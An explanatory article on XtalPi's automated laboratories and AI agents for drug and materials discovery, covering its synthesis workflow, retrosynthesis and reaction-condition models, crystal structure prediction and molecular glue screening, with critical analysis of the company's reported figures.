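# XtalPi's robotic laboratories and closed-loop AI experimentation

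## What the laboratories contain and how they make a molecule

XtalPi is a Chinese company that uses AI models and automated laboratories to discover drugs and materials. It is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. Its software proposes experiments, robotic workstations carry them out, and the results, including failures, go back into the models and change what they propose next. This cycle is called a closed loop. XtalPi runs it for its own research and for paying customers, and also builds laboratory machines that customers install in their own facilities.

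### From crystal prediction to robots

Three physicists trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the company in 2015, although a press release from XtalPi (2023) gave the year as 2014. When the company applied for a stock-market listing in November 2023, under the name QuantumPharm, it told investors that its founders saw in 2014 how cloud computing would make large, precise molecular calculations practical. They established the company the following year. More recent publicity from XtalPi (2026) also gives 2015.

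XtalPi began by predicting how molecules pack into crystals. In 2016 it made an accurate prediction in a blind test run by the drug company Pfizer, and a long partnership followed. It then moved on to designing drug molecules. These designs had to be checked with real chemicals, so the company built a "wet" laboratory alongside its computing. As customers asked for more compounds, it developed robots to make them faster. According to XtalPi's *The New Infrastructure of Medicine* (2026), a press release about its chemistry service, it began selling synthesis to other companies in early 2021. It listed in Hong Kong in June 2024 and raised HK$989.3 million, the South China Morning Post reported.

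Drug chemists work in a repeating design-make-test-analyze (DMTA) cycle. They design a molecule, make it, test it (for instance, to see whether it blocks a particular protein) and use the results to design the next one. Making the molecule is one of the slowest and most expensive steps, and design software has widened the gap between designing and making. AI can generate hundreds of designs while chemists may make only a few by hand, according to an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN about another automated chemistry platform. Chemists then tend to pick the molecules that are easiest to make, which may not be the ones most likely to work.

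In the short term, XtalPi is trying to increase the number of molecules one chemist can move forward at the same time. Cutting the time per molecule from weeks to days is a separate, long-term aim that depends on equipment and algorithms still in development. So the main gain to expect from the present laboratories is more work in parallel.

### Machines and sites

A workstation is an automated unit that performs one or more laboratory operations. Small amounts of powder are among the hardest things for it to handle, because powders clump, flow unevenly and cling to surfaces through static charge, and each one behaves differently. XtalPi makes two machines for dispensing them, described on its product page *Autonomous Lab Solution*. The ChemPlus is a benchtop dispenser for doses from 1 mg to 20 g. The NeoDispenser handles doses under 5 mg, using vision software to assess the powder and adjust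 the dispensing as it goes. It dispenses directly from the original vial, so little of a scarce compound is wasted. XtalPi gives a precision of ±0.5 mg for both machines. That is negligible for a gram, but if the tolerance applies at the bottom of the range, it is a tenth of a 5 mg dose and half of a 1 mg dose.

The XmartChem workstation covers a larger part of the process. XtalPi's *XmartChem Intelligent Synthesis Workstation* lists nine stages: experimental design, preparation, programming, dispensing of solids and liquids, reaction with heating and stirring, sampling and dilution, filtration, chemical analysis, and output of results. Robot arms with four or six axes move samples between the modules. For reactions that air or moisture would spoil, the equipment sits inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber with an inert atmosphere. A chemist sets up the run on a touchscreen, starting from templates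 for common reactions or importing parameters in a batch. XtalPi also describes an integrated synthesis and analysis workstation that runs 72 reactions at 8 mL or 36 at 40 mL, between room temperature and 140°C.

Driverless vehicles carry material from one station to the next. Scheduling software turns an experiment into machine steps, matches them to equipment and handles exceptions. According to XtalPi's *Defining the Next-Generation R&D Paradigm Through AI for Science*, the system also allocates computing power and staff based on current availability and flags anomalies during a run.

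XtalPi's main laboratories are in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Boston. The Shanghai site became its largest in China when the company opened a new facility there in 2023. XtalPi says its synthesis service has more than 300 synthetic chemists, with 4,000 square metres of automated laboratory and 5,000 of traditional laboratory across Shanghai and Shenzhen.

The number of machines has grown. In August 2023 XtalPi planned more than 100 automated workstations and clusters for the Shanghai site alone. AiFChem, its chemistry division, later listed "more than 200 robots" for its reaction platform on a web page with a 2025 copyright notice. XtalPi gave the newest figure in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), published that August. It had deployed more than 300 workstations worldwide, across over 20 categories of research. Because these figures cover one site's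 planned equipment, one division's robots and the whole company's workstations, they can't be used to calculate a reliable growth rate.

The figure of 300 most likely leaves out machines at customers' sites. XtalPi's *Accelerating Drug Discovery with AI and Next-Generation Automation* places "over 300 automated robotic workstations" inside the 10,000 or more square metres of laboratory that the company operates. On an undated web page, XtalPi calls the 300 a single cluster under one AI scheduling system and describes customers' installations separately. The phrase "deployed worldwide" in the interim results is vaguer. It could cover both XtalPi's own machines and its customers', and the same passage also mentions systems for external customers. None of these sources breaks the total down by site or owner, so it may still include some machines at customers' sites.

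### One job in ten steps

XtalPi gives its most complete account of how the laboratories make a molecule in describing Agentic Synthesis, a platform it launched commercially in the first half of 2026. The platform mainly produces compound libraries, which are sets of related molecules for testing. Predictive models supply the chemistry, robots and instruments do the physical work, and seven agents coordinate the two. Each agent is a program built on a language model that plans steps, calls other software and starts actions. Each does a job that a person on a chemistry team would otherwise do. XtalPi names the agents and the ten steps. Its other descriptions of the synthesis service show more clearly where people are still involved, but they cover more than this platform.

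Step 1 is to confirm the target. A chemist types in ordinary language which molecule to make and how many sets of reaction conditions to try. The PM (project management) Agent then coordinates the job. People still decide which molecule to make and why.

Step 2 is to obtain the building blocks, the smaller molecules that join to form the target. The Procurement Agent monitors incoming materials and warns when stock runs low, and the software checks that the materials for the job have arrived. XtalPi describes no robot for unpacking deliveries, so staff presumably unpack them.

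In step 3 the software works out the reaction route. One model predicts whether the planned reaction is likely to work and recommends conditions such as the solvent, catalyst and temperature. Interactive tools work backwards from the target to its starting materials, and a chemist can examine and change the route before any machine starts.

In step 4, the Experiment Agent starts and schedules the reaction, and the system creates the experimental record. Robots weigh and dispense the reagents, and instruments heat and stir the mixture. The workstation then takes a small sample, dilutes it, filters it and sends it for analysis. The IPC (in-process control) Agent then assesses whether the reaction has succeeded.

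It makes that judgement using liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LCMS). The chromatography pushes the mixture through a packed column, and the components come out at different times, each shown as a peak on a chart. The mass spectrometer measures the mass of the molecules in each peak. If the target has a mass of 485 units, the software typically looks for a signal at 486, because the molecule tends to pick up a proton in the instrument. A light detector measures the area of the same peak, which gives a rough idea of how much product has formed. On the XtalPi workstation, the software calculates the product's peak area and determines whether the product is good enough for the next reaction step. If it is, the job continues. If not, the chemist or the system can try other conditions or drop the molecule.

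XtalPi reported that its software read 95% of LCMS results correctly overall, and 98% of those it rated as high-confidence. XtalPi did not say how many spectra it tested, who determined the correct answers, or how many results were rated high-confidence. The error rate also counts two kinds of mistake together: false passes, which send failed reactions to purification and waste machine time, and false failures, which discard molecules the laboratory has made. At 95% accuracy, 10,000 readings would contain about 500 mistakes.

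In May 2026 XtalPi reported that software judged over 70% of LCMS samples on its own, which would leave less than 30% for chemists to read. This figure doesn't measure how accurate the software's judgments were.

Step 5, workup, removes leftover reagents and solvents from the crude mixture. It looks less automated than the reaction. A dedicated team at XtalPi processes samples centrally along a standard workflow, which the company credits with an efficiency gain of about 30%. But only 30% of the tasks that follow synthesis are managed centrally, and individual chemists presumably handle much of the rest.

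Step 6 is separation and purification. A pump drives the mixture through another column, this time to collect the product, and the Purification Agent tracks the work orders. An algorithm helps with high-pressure separation, the finer of the two methods used. The column, the solvents and how quickly the solvents' proportions change all matter, because a poor combination lets an impurity come out with the product.

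XtalPi reported an "automation rate" of 76% for high-pressure separation. It did not define the term, which probably means the share of separations that the algorithm handled without a chemist setting them up. The figure does not measure purity or how much product was recovered. XtalPi also reported that the first-delivery success rate rose from 83% to 94%. That rate presumably counts products that were acceptable when first delivered after purification. If so, failures fell by nearly two-thirds, from 17% to 6%, which saves a good deal of repeated work. XtalPi did not report the number of samples or whether the compounds before and after were equally difficult, so some of the improvement could come from easier molecules.

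The coarser method, medium-pressure chromatography, still involves more people. XtalPi manages half of its purification work through a central platform, where a control group runs 10 to 12 column machines, some unattended at night.

Step 7 is lyophilization, or freeze-drying. The equipment freezes the purified solution and lowers the pressure until the ice turns directly to vapour, leaving a dry solid that staff can weigh and store. AI has little role in this step. A QR code identifies the sample from purification to delivery, so staff do not have to re-enter the same data at each station.

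Step 8 is quality control, where nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) helps confirm the molecule's structure. A correct mass from LCMS does not prove that the laboratory has made the right molecule, because two molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement have the same mass. In a strong magnetic field, the nuclei of atoms such as hydrogen respond to radio waves at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them. The resulting spectrum shows how many hydrogens there are in each kind of surroundings, and the software compares it with what the intended structure should produce. The QC Agent manages the check and the confirmation of the structure. A sample whose spectrum does not fit should not ship, even if it passed LCMS in step 4.

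According to XtalPi, the NMR algorithm automatically analyzed more than 70% of the spectra in four projects. The rest would need a chemist. XtalPi did not report how often the algorithm's analyses were correct. An error rate would be more informative than the share of spectra analyzed, because this is the last scientific check before a customer receives the compound.

The Delivery Agent takes over for step 9, packaging and shipment. XtalPi sends 60% of deliveries through the pipeline that uses the single QR code. The agent is software, so staff or machines must still pack the vials. In step 10, analysis and review, software checks the electronic notebook and drafts the final report, and the results become available to the models. Chemists decide what the results mean for the next round of design.

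XtalPi states that the system can complete the whole workflow autonomously once a chemist has described the target, but it did not say what share of jobs finish that way. The three coverage figures, about 70% for LCMS, 76% for high-pressure separation and 70% for NMR, allow a very rough estimate. If they applied to the same jobs and were independent, about 37% of jobs would get through all three stages without a chemist (0.70 × 0.76 × 0.70). Independence is probably too pessimistic, because a molecule that is simple at one stage is likely to be simple at the others. If the same easy molecules passed every stage, the share could approach 70%. At least about 30% of jobs, and perhaps most of them, would therefore still need a person at one or more of these stages, before counting workup and packing.

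Some of XtalPi's output figures count experiments, and others count finished compounds. XtalPi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that agents drove more than 10,000 synthesis experiments a week. *Discovery Chemistry*, XtalPi's page for customers of its synthesis service, offers delivery of up to 600 compounds a week. One compound can take several reactions, and many experiments only compare conditions, so the gap between the two figures is not a failure rate. 1stOncology's *XtalPi Receives Second Payment from DoveTree*, a company announcement about a drug partnership, reports that 3,000 to 4,000 new molecules were made and tested in two to three months, with more than 80% of syntheses succeeding. That is roughly 230 to 460 molecules a week, well below the advertised maximum.

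### Systems, services and revenue

XtalPi reports its income from the laboratories under its AI4S ("AI for science") Intelligent Solutions segment. One half of the segment sells services. Customers order compounds or building blocks and pay either for chemists' time or for each piece of work. They can also order from a virtual library of molecules that XtalPi has not yet made but expects to be able to make. The new library business received orders for more than 20,000 molecules in the first half of 2026.

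The other half of the segment builds systems for customers to run themselves. The American drug company Eli Lilly signed two contracts, each worth at least RMB10 million. Under one, XtalPi delivered a compound storage system to Lilly's research centre in Shanghai. The system stores and retrieves compounds, dispenses tiny amounts of powder and prepares samples in DMSO, a solvent commonly used in drug testing. The other contract is for high-throughput experimentation (HTE), which means running many small reactions in parallel to find the conditions that work best. The HTE system's core is a glovebox where machines dispense reagents, run reactions, and dilute and filter the products without water or oxygen. By the end of June the first HTE system had passed its factory acceptance test, and XtalPi had trained the users. The test shows that the machine meets its specification, but it is too early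 to tell how much faster Lilly's chemists will work.

JW Pharmaceutical, a South Korean company, bought a synthesis workstation and software for analysis and for improving reaction conditions. The software uses Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that chooses each new trial based on the results so far. XtalPi completed delivery in April 2026. It expects the system to raise JW's synthesis success rate and shorten development, but it has not reported a measured improvement.

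A semi-standardized version of the synthesis workstation has gone to 13 customers, which suggests that XtalPi no longer has to design every system from scratch. Some of its machines are also used outside drug discovery. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *晶泰科技AI自主实验工作站落地中石化* (2026) that a workstation for the oil company Sinopec's petrochemical research institute in Shanghai had begun operating. The workstation measures how substances adsorb onto materials.

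*AI-enabled pharmaceutical R&D market growing quickly* (Li, 2026) compared XtalPi's business to that of a contract research organization, a company that does research for drug makers for a fee. The comparison suits the laboratories well. Their segment brought in RMB193.5 million in the first half of 2026, up 136.4% from a year earlier and about half of the group's revenue. The group made a net loss of RMB224.9 million, after a profit of RMB75.6 million in the same period of 2025. The earlier profit owed much to a one-off payment of US$51 million for licensing drug projects.

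Neither the segment's fast growth nor the group's loss shows whether the laboratories make money, because the growth is in revenue before costs and the loss covers the whole company, including drug development. XtalPi attributed the loss to lower group revenue and a 66.0% rise in research and development spending. It said some of the increase went to autonomous laboratories and agents.

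## How the models choose reactions and learn from results

XtalPi uses SureRoute to choose a reaction and SureRXN to recommend the conditions for running it. When good conditions are hard to predict, a third system, Agentic HTE, searches for them by experiment.

### Choosing a route

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials. A chemist picks a bond in the target, imagines cutting it, and works out which two smaller molecules would react to form it. The chemist then repeats the process on any molecule that no supplier sells. A mistake at one step makes all the planning that follows from it useless.

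In *SureRoute* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues at XtalPi describe a system with four layers. Several retrosynthesis models each propose up to ten ways of making the target in one step. A set of rules called ChemHarness then checks the proposals, and a ranking step moves routes that pass the check up the list. In the fourth layer, chemists' rejections of bad routes lead to changes in the rules.

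The first layer uses several models because each fails on different molecules. To combine their lists, SureRoute gives each route a score:

$$s(c) = \sum_{m} \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_m(c)}$$

Here c is a candidate route, and the sum covers every model m that proposed it. The constant k keeps a single first place from counting too heavily. Zhou and colleagues do not give its value, so this example uses 60. If one of three models ranks route A first and the other two do not propose it, route A scores 1/61, or 0.016. If the three models rank route B third, fourth and second, it scores 1/63 + 1/64 + 1/62, or 0.048. Route B therefore ranks above route A, although no model put it first.

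This method rewards agreement, which is a problem when the models share a mistake. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the target contains a carboxylic acid next to an ether (an oxygen atom that links two carbon groups). Cutting the ether gives two simple molecules. One has the acid and a phenol (an OH group on an aromatic ring), and the other has a bromine atom for the phenol to replace. The atoms balance, and the reaction looks like a textbook way to make an ether.

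The route that forms the ether while the carboxylic acid is unmasked fails because the reaction needs a base to remove a proton from the phenol, and the acid gives up its proton more easily. The acid therefore reacts first, and the product is an ester instead of the ether. The published route forms the ether earlier, while the acid is still masked, and frees the acid in the last step. All seven specialized models in the comparison ranked the failing route first, as did two of three general language models, so pooling their votes would not have helped.

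ChemHarness looks for this kind of competition between reactive groups. It also checks whether the reaction has a plausible mechanism and how closely it resembles known reactions. The ranking then applies four criteria in order:

1. A published reaction for exactly this target goes first.
2. Routes with no competing group go above routes with one.
3. Routes that more closely resemble known reactions go higher.
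4. The pooled score settles any remaining ties.

### The test on 350 molecules

Zhou and colleagues tested SureRoute on 350 molecules from industrial projects. They counted a hit when a proposed route matched one that experts had validated. XtalPi chemists also inspected each system's top route and labeled it a "chemical hallucination" if it had a competing reactive group or no plausible mechanism.

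| System | Top route matched | Match in top five | Top route unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven specialized models | 30.3–33.1% | 40.3–49.4% | 14.3–19.7% |
| Three general language models | 21.1–30.9% | 38.3–54.0% | 18.9–27.4% |
| SureRoute without ChemHarness | 53.1% | 72.3% | not reported |
| Full SureRoute | 74.3% | 78.6% | 4.6% |

A route counted as a miss can still be good. In the ether example, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed making the acid by oxidizing an aldehyde. ChemHarness passed that route, but it counted as a miss because it differed from the reference. The 4.6% figure, about 16 molecules, is therefore the better guide to how often SureRoute would mislead a chemist.

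XtalPi selected the molecules for this internal benchmark, and its own chemists inspected the routes. Zhou and colleagues also do not say whether the cases that shaped the rules included any of these 350 molecules. If they did, SureRoute had an advantage over the other systems.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rules. The full system's first route was correct 74.3% of the time, while the pooled models' top five included the correct route 72.3% of the time, so reordering those five could not have produced the result. Some correct routes must have come from further down the pool or from the literature search, which puts published reactions first. Zhou and colleagues say they excluded literature matches from the main comparison "when needed", but they don't say when that was. Part of the 21-point gain may therefore come from looking up known answers.

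In another test, the researchers used ChemHarness to reorder the top ten routes from each of the other systems. The share of unsound top routes fell below 1% for every model except Chemformer, where it fell to 6.9% because some of its lists contained no acceptable route. These rates show that the sorting works, but they count only errors that ChemHarness can detect.

SureRoute's rate also fell in this test, from 4.6% to zero, even though it already uses ChemHarness. This is probably because SureRoute normally puts literature matches ahead of the competition check, while this test used the check alone. The 4.6% rate is therefore the better estimate for the system as a whole, although XtalPi's August 2026 press release advertised a "zero-hallucination" engine.

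The benchmark did not involve making the molecules. *ReTRACE* (2026), a paper about another retrosynthesis agent, describes a laboratory test on only two molecules. Chemists could change the reagents, the protecting groups and the order of the reactions, and they recorded every change. Such a test shows whether the core of a route can work after experts repair it.

In July 2026, 雷峰网's *晶泰科技发布AI4S原生操作系统 XtalPi Science ，以多智能体矩阵开启自主科学发现新范式* (2026), a news report on a product launch, gave a lower first-route accuracy for SureRoute of 51.7%, which matches an earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues. Between the two versions, SureRoute's score without ChemHarness rose from 34.3% to 53.1%, while every competitor's score stayed the same. The change must therefore come from SureRoute's own pool of models or from how XtalPi scored it, and neither version explains which.

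The share of unsound routes stayed at exactly 4.6%, even though the number of correct top routes rose by about 79. New top routes would probably have changed that share at least slightly, so XtalPi may have improved the system without repeating the inspection. In that case, the 4.6% describes the older version.

### Choosing the conditions

SureRXN estimates whether a planned reaction will work and recommends conditions for it. XtalPi reports an experimental success rate of over 90% and an average of 1.19 experiments. According to 雷峰网, conventional synthesis takes 5 to 10 attempts per target.

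The first two figures, a success rate of over 90% and an average of 1.19 attempts, do not quite fit the simplest model, in which every attempt has the same independent chance of success. A 90% chance would give an average of 1/0.9, or 1.11 attempts, while an average of 1.19 would imply a success rate of 84%. Both figures can still be right if the failures are concentrated in difficult molecules. For example, if 90 out of 100 molecules work the first time and the other ten need 1.9 more experiments each on average, the total is 119 experiments. Alternatively, "over 90%" may count every molecule that the laboratory eventually made, including those that needed a second try.

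The comparison with 5 to 10 attempts is weaker, because XtalPi has not reported trying both methods on the same molecules. SureRXN can also advise against a reaction before anyone runs it. If the success rate covers only reactions it approved, some of the improvement comes from avoiding difficult reactions.

XtalPi has published more detail on how well its models predict failure. AiFChem compared them with chemists on two common types of reaction, using 100 examples of each. Suzuki couplings join two carbon fragments using a metal catalyst, and in SNAr reactions an incoming group replaces an atom such as fluorine on an aromatic ring. The chemists classed as experienced had either a doctorate or a master's degree plus more than five years' experience.

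| Correct predictions | AI model | Experienced chemists | Less experienced chemists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki, successful reactions | 89% | 84% | 78% |
| Suzuki, failed reactions | 81% | 39% | 48% |
| SNAr, successful reactions | 81% | 81% | 73% |
| SNAr, failed reactions | 89% | 49% | 38% |

The model was little or no better than experienced chemists at predicting which reactions would work, but it was better at predicting failures, where the chemists were too optimistic. With successes and failures weighted equally, the model scored 85% on both reaction types, and the experienced chemists scored about 62% and 65%. 雷峰网 gave a wider range for chemists' accuracy on failures, 38 to 60%. The upper end presumably comes from a comparison that isn't in AiFChem's charts.

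### Searching for better conditions

A chemist starts Agentic HTE by describing a reaction and the goal in ordinary language. The software chooses a set of conditions, writes an experimental plan and schedules the machines. Robots run the reactions in parallel, instruments measure the products, and the software uses the results to plan the next set.

XtalPi says this shortens a cycle of high-throughput experimentation from three or four weeks to about six days. Most of the saving probably comes from faster planning and analysis and less waiting for somebody to decide what to do next, since automation doesn't make the chemicals react faster.

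The search is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. Eight solvents, six bases, ten catalysts and four temperatures give 1,920 combinations, and a workstation that runs 72 reactions at once can try fewer than 4% of them in one batch. XtalPi does not name the method that Agentic HTE uses to choose among them. The system it sold to JW Pharmaceutical uses Bayesian optimization, which suits this kind of problem.

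Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untested combination, the model gives a predicted yield and a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose the best yield so far is 62% and three combinations remain:

| Conditions | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 3 points | 68 |
| B | 58% | 12 points | 70 |
| C | 40% | 10 points | 50 |

One simple rule is to choose the highest sum, so the next experiment uses B. Its predicted yield is lower than A's, but its true yield could be much higher, and the model will learn more from the result. If B gives 74%, the model raises its predictions for similar conditions; if it gives 45%, the model lowers them, and A probably comes next. In practice the software would choose a whole batch this way, varied enough that the reactions do not all test the same idea.

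Bayesian optimization needs relatively few experiments, but it has typically worked poorly with many variables. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Accelerates Process Optimization of Penicillin Production*, which XtalPi lists among its publications, addresses that weakness in drug manufacturing.

Showing that the software chooses experiments well requires comparing its choices with an alternative, not just measuring a shorter cycle. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) reports such a comparison for a different agent, which selected finished reactions to measure. In a simulation that replayed real data, the agent reached the highest-yielding reaction at about its seventh measurement, against an average of 14.5 for a random order. XtalPi's figure of six days measures speed, and a count of experiments would also be useful.

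### What returns to the models

XtalPi says its laboratories produce over 50,000 reaction yields and 300,000 pieces of process data each month. It does not define process data, which probably includes measurements such as temperatures and dispensed amounts. The company has accumulated over 500,000 experimental records, about 80% of them from failed experiments.

That failure rate and SureRXN's success rate of over 90% probably come from different experiments. The records go back years and include searches in which most conditions were bound to do badly, while SureRXN's rate covers reactions run under its recommended conditions.

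On its website, XtalPi gives a larger total of more than 2 million "reaction data" and a lower monthly output of more than 30,000 yields. The monthly figure may be older. The totals could agree if each experimental record holds about four pieces of data, such as a yield and several conditions. The 2 million could also include reactions from papers and patents, which XtalPi combines with its own results. Since the website does not define "reaction data", 500,000 is the safer figure for the company's recorded experiments.

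Failed reactions are valuable data because chemists rarely publish them. In *The Data-Centric Paradigm in Synthetic Chemistry* (2025), Yang and Zhang of XtalPi cite models trained on more than 10,000 published Suzuki couplings. These models chose solvents and bases no better than a rule that picks the ones chemists use most often. Published data show which conditions chemists tried and liked, but seldom how other conditions would have performed.

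Yang and Zhang also blame inconsistent methods. Two laboratories can report different yields for the same reaction if one measures the crude mixture and the other weighs the purified product. Robots that follow one protocol remove much of this variation. Even clean records of successes and failures do not show why a reaction failed, so the researchers want to add calculations of how reactions proceed.

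### Learning without reinforcing mistakes

Robots collect standardized data on each common reaction type. These laboratory results help retrain predictive models such as SureRXN by adjusting their parameters. Chemists' rejections change a different part of the system.

The system logs a failure when a chemist rejects SureRoute's top route, or when a separate prediction of the reaction's outcome disagrees with a route that ChemHarness passed. XtalPi can then tighten a ChemHarness rule that missed a reactive group, or add an exception to one that was too strict, without retraining the models that propose routes. Chemists can also read the rules and see which one led to a decision, which is much harder with a trained model.

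Zhou and colleagues argue that a self-improving loop is only as reliable as its checker. Some retrosynthesis systems train on routes they found themselves. If such a system also scores its own routes, it may count the failed ether reaction as a success and learn to propose similar reactions. Laboratory tests would catch the mistake, but they are slow and expensive. ChemHarness takes milliseconds, and its result does not depend on how confident the model was.

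This is a good reason to keep the checker separate, but the system then depends on the rules and the chemists who correct them. If a chemist does not notice a flaw, the system has no rejection to learn from. In AiFChem's comparison, chemists recognized fewer than half of the reactions that failed. Zhou and colleagues describe this loop as running "entirely within the computational domain", so a failed synthesis does not automatically correct a rule. They also do not report how much any set of rule changes improved the results.

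Retraining on laboratory data has a similar weakness if the laboratory records the wrong outcome. The unwanted ester in the ether example has the same mass as the target, so it could be recorded as a success if checked only by LCMS, and many screening reactions probably never reach the NMR check. XtalPi does not say how it corrects such labels before training. It lists continuous learning among the abilities its AI still needs to improve, and says a shortage of high-quality data holds the field back.

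### Coordinating the work

XtalPi launched XtalPi Science in July 2026 to give users access to its models, agents and robotic laboratories in one place. The platform's Genius Agent breaks a research goal into tasks and assigns them to specialized agents and tools. For a drug project, it might search patents, propose molecules, predict their properties and plan their synthesis before sending work to the robots. It can then change the remaining tasks based on the results.

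A September upgrade to XtalPi Science added more than 80 tools and reusable procedures, as 中金在线 reported in *“中国版Claude Science”全面升级* (2026). In an internal test, medicinal chemists who did not know which system had suggested each molecule considered 90% of XtalPi Science's suggestions worth taking to an experiment, compared with 70% of Claude's. The article does not give the number of molecules or the version of Claude, and a chemist's approval does not show that a molecule works.

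According to 雷峰网, scientists keep the final say over research goals and the choice of route. 中金在线 reports that in XtalPi's own compound-library project, scientists first set the delivery requirements, budget and deadline, and the agent then organizes materials, experiments, testing and delivery. Scientists and the agent decide together whether the materials are right, how to adjust a reaction and whether the product is good enough.

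XtalPi says the system reduced experts' analysis and decision-making work in this project by 80%. A team of 15 chemists now delivers more than 20,000 "reaction data and physical molecules" a month. That total includes both measurements and finished compounds, so it doesn't show how many molecules each chemist makes.

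## Crystallization, biological screening and materials

### Why crystal form matters

The same molecule can often pack into more than one crystal structure, each called a polymorph. A drug's polymorphs can differ in shelf life, melting point and how well they dissolve, which affects how much of the drug reaches the blood.

Abbott Laboratories began selling capsules of ritonavir, an HIV drug, in 1996, when it knew of only one crystal form. In 1998 batches started to fail their dissolution tests because a second form, more stable and much less soluble, had crystallized inside the capsules. Traces of the new form could seed more of it, so the company struggled to make the old one again. Abbott took the capsules off the market that year, and patients had to switch to a liquid until a reformulated capsule was ready.

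The more stable form is less soluble because its crystals take more energy to pull apart. At body temperature, a difference of 2 kJ/mol, typical for two polymorphs, roughly halves the solubility.

Drug companies look for polymorphs by crystallizing a compound in many ways. Robots dissolve small portions in different solvents, then cool the solution, evaporate the solvent or add a second liquid that forces the solid out. Testing every combination of twenty solvents, three temperatures and four techniques takes 240 experiments. X-ray diffraction then identifies each solid. The rays scatter at angles that depend on the spacing between layers of molecules, so each polymorph gives its own pattern of peaks. *A Robust Crystal Structure Prediction Method to Support Small Molecule Drug Development* points out that these screens are slow and expensive, and that they can still miss an important form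 because nobody can try every condition.

Crystal structure prediction software generates many possible packings, calculates the energy of each, and recalculates the best ones more precisely. In an abstract for the Crystallization Summit (2025), XtalPi explains that the ranking can show whether experiments have already found the most stable polymorph. If the most stable form found in the laboratory matches the lowest-energy predicted structure, there is probably nothing more stable to find. If it matches the third-lowest, either of the first two could appear later, as a more stable form of ritonavir did, and the robots can search for them.

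The ranking depends on how accurate the calculated energies are. If the calculation can be wrong by 2 kJ/mol, a predicted structure that is 1 kJ/mol lower in energy than the known form may not be more stable. Some predicted structures also never form in practice, because the molecules settle into another arrangement first.

Temperature can change the order too. The stable form is the one with the lowest free energy:

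$$G = H - TS$$

Here H is roughly the energy of the packing, T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy, which is higher when the molecules have more freedom to move. Suppose Form A's H is 2 kJ/mol lower than Form B's, but B has 6 J/mol more entropy per degree. The two are equally stable at 2,000/6, or 333 kelvin, which is about 60°C. A is more stable below that temperature and B above it, so a factory that dries the drug at 80°C could make the wrong form.

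### XtalGazer

XtalGazer, XtalPi's crystallization platform, combines the company's structure prediction software with automated experiments and a tool that recommends crystallization strategies. The software can also predict crystal shape from the solvent, temperature and supersaturation (how far the amount of dissolved drug exceeds the solution's normal limit). Long needles flow and filter badly, so a manufacturer that expects them can change the conditions or plan to mill the crystals.

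XtalPi's *Crystal Structure Prediction (CSP) De-risks Polymorph Instability* describes a project on a drug ingredient with three known polymorphs, Forms A, B and C. The company predicted the low-energy structures and found all three among them. It then compared their stability across a range of temperatures and worked out the crystal structure of Form C. The project took eight weeks. Finding the known forms is a useful check, because a method that missed a known form could not be trusted to find an unknown one. It is a weaker check than a blind test because XtalPi knew which forms it was looking for.

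In another case from its *Application Notes*, XtalPi took two weeks to solve the structure of a compound that crystallized poorly. It combined a targeted prediction with MicroED, which uses an electron beam to study crystals too small for ordinary X-ray work.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), which keeps the main database of molecular crystal structures, runs blind tests in which groups predict structures that the organizers keep secret. XtalPi's *2024 Annual Report* calls the company "a top performer" in the seventh test but gives no score. CCDC's product page *Manage CSP Landscapes* names XtalPi among the most commonly used providers of structure predictions, which is better evidence of demand than of accuracy.

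### Molecular glues

Crystallization comes late in a drug project. Earlier, chemists need to know whether a molecule has a useful effect on its target, and the XGlue platform connects synthesis to the biological tests for this.

A molecular glue is a small molecule that makes two proteins bind to each other. In the most common use, one protein causes disease and the other belongs to the cell's waste-disposal system. Once they bind, the cell tags the harmful protein and destroys it. This can work on proteins that have no deep pocket for an ordinary drug to block. But glues are hard to design because the binding surface exists only when both proteins and the glue come together, and a small change to the molecule can ruin the fit.

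XtalPi has a virtual library of millions of possible glues and a physical library of tens of thousands of compounds to build from. The platform makes and tests hundreds to more than 1,000 compounds a week, and the results go back into the models that design the next batch. Testing a million molecules would take about 19 years even at 1,000 a week, so the platform depends on the models to select promising ones.

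Testing compounds soon after synthesis helps chemists choose which to make next. At 500 compounds a week, a laboratory that waits four weeks for results makes 2,000 more molecules before the first results arrive. Many of those may share a flaw that the first tests would have revealed. A shorter wait also allows more rounds. A team can complete six full cycles in a quarter if each takes two weeks, but only two if each takes six weeks.

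Chemists can save time by skipping purification and testing the crude reaction mixture, an approach called direct-to-biology. XtalPi lists a tool called D2B for fast synthesis and rapid activity screening, which probably refers to this approach, but it doesn't say whether XGlue uses it. The top rate of over 1,000 compounds a week is well above the 600 that XtalPi's synthesis service offers to deliver, which would make sense if some compounds went straight to testing. An impurity could cause the measured effect, or a good molecule could look weak because the reaction made little of it. Chemists would need to repeat promising results with purified samples.

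XtalPi says that some of its glue programs produced very potent compounds in about three months, triggering destruction of the target at picomolar concentrations (below a billionth of a mole per litre). The company also found active compounds for targets with no publicly reported glue. It has not published the structures, the number of compounds tested or the number of rounds, so it is impossible to tell how much of the speed came from the models and how much from testing many molecules. It plans to move the programs into preclinical development in 2027. By then the glues will also need to be selective, since one that destroys other proteins could be toxic.

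XtalPi and its partner Signet Therapeutics use organoids, small lab-grown tissues that imitate an organ, to test for toxicity. Their heart model predicted drug toxicity with 81.25% accuracy, compared with 43.75% for conventional methods. Those percentages equal 13 and 7 out of 16, so the test may have covered as few as 16 drugs. The difference is encouraging, but in a test that small, a few different results would change it a lot.

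### From recipe to solar cell

Perovskites are a family of crystals, and the ones in solar cells usually contain lead and a halogen such as iodine. Manufacturers can deposit them from solution, which could make them cheaper than silicon. Light frees electrons in the perovskite layer. A thin layer on one side carries the electrons away, and a thin layer on the other side carries away the positive charges they leave behind. The cell's efficiency depends on dozens of choices about ingredients and processing, so improving it is a good problem for a closed loop.

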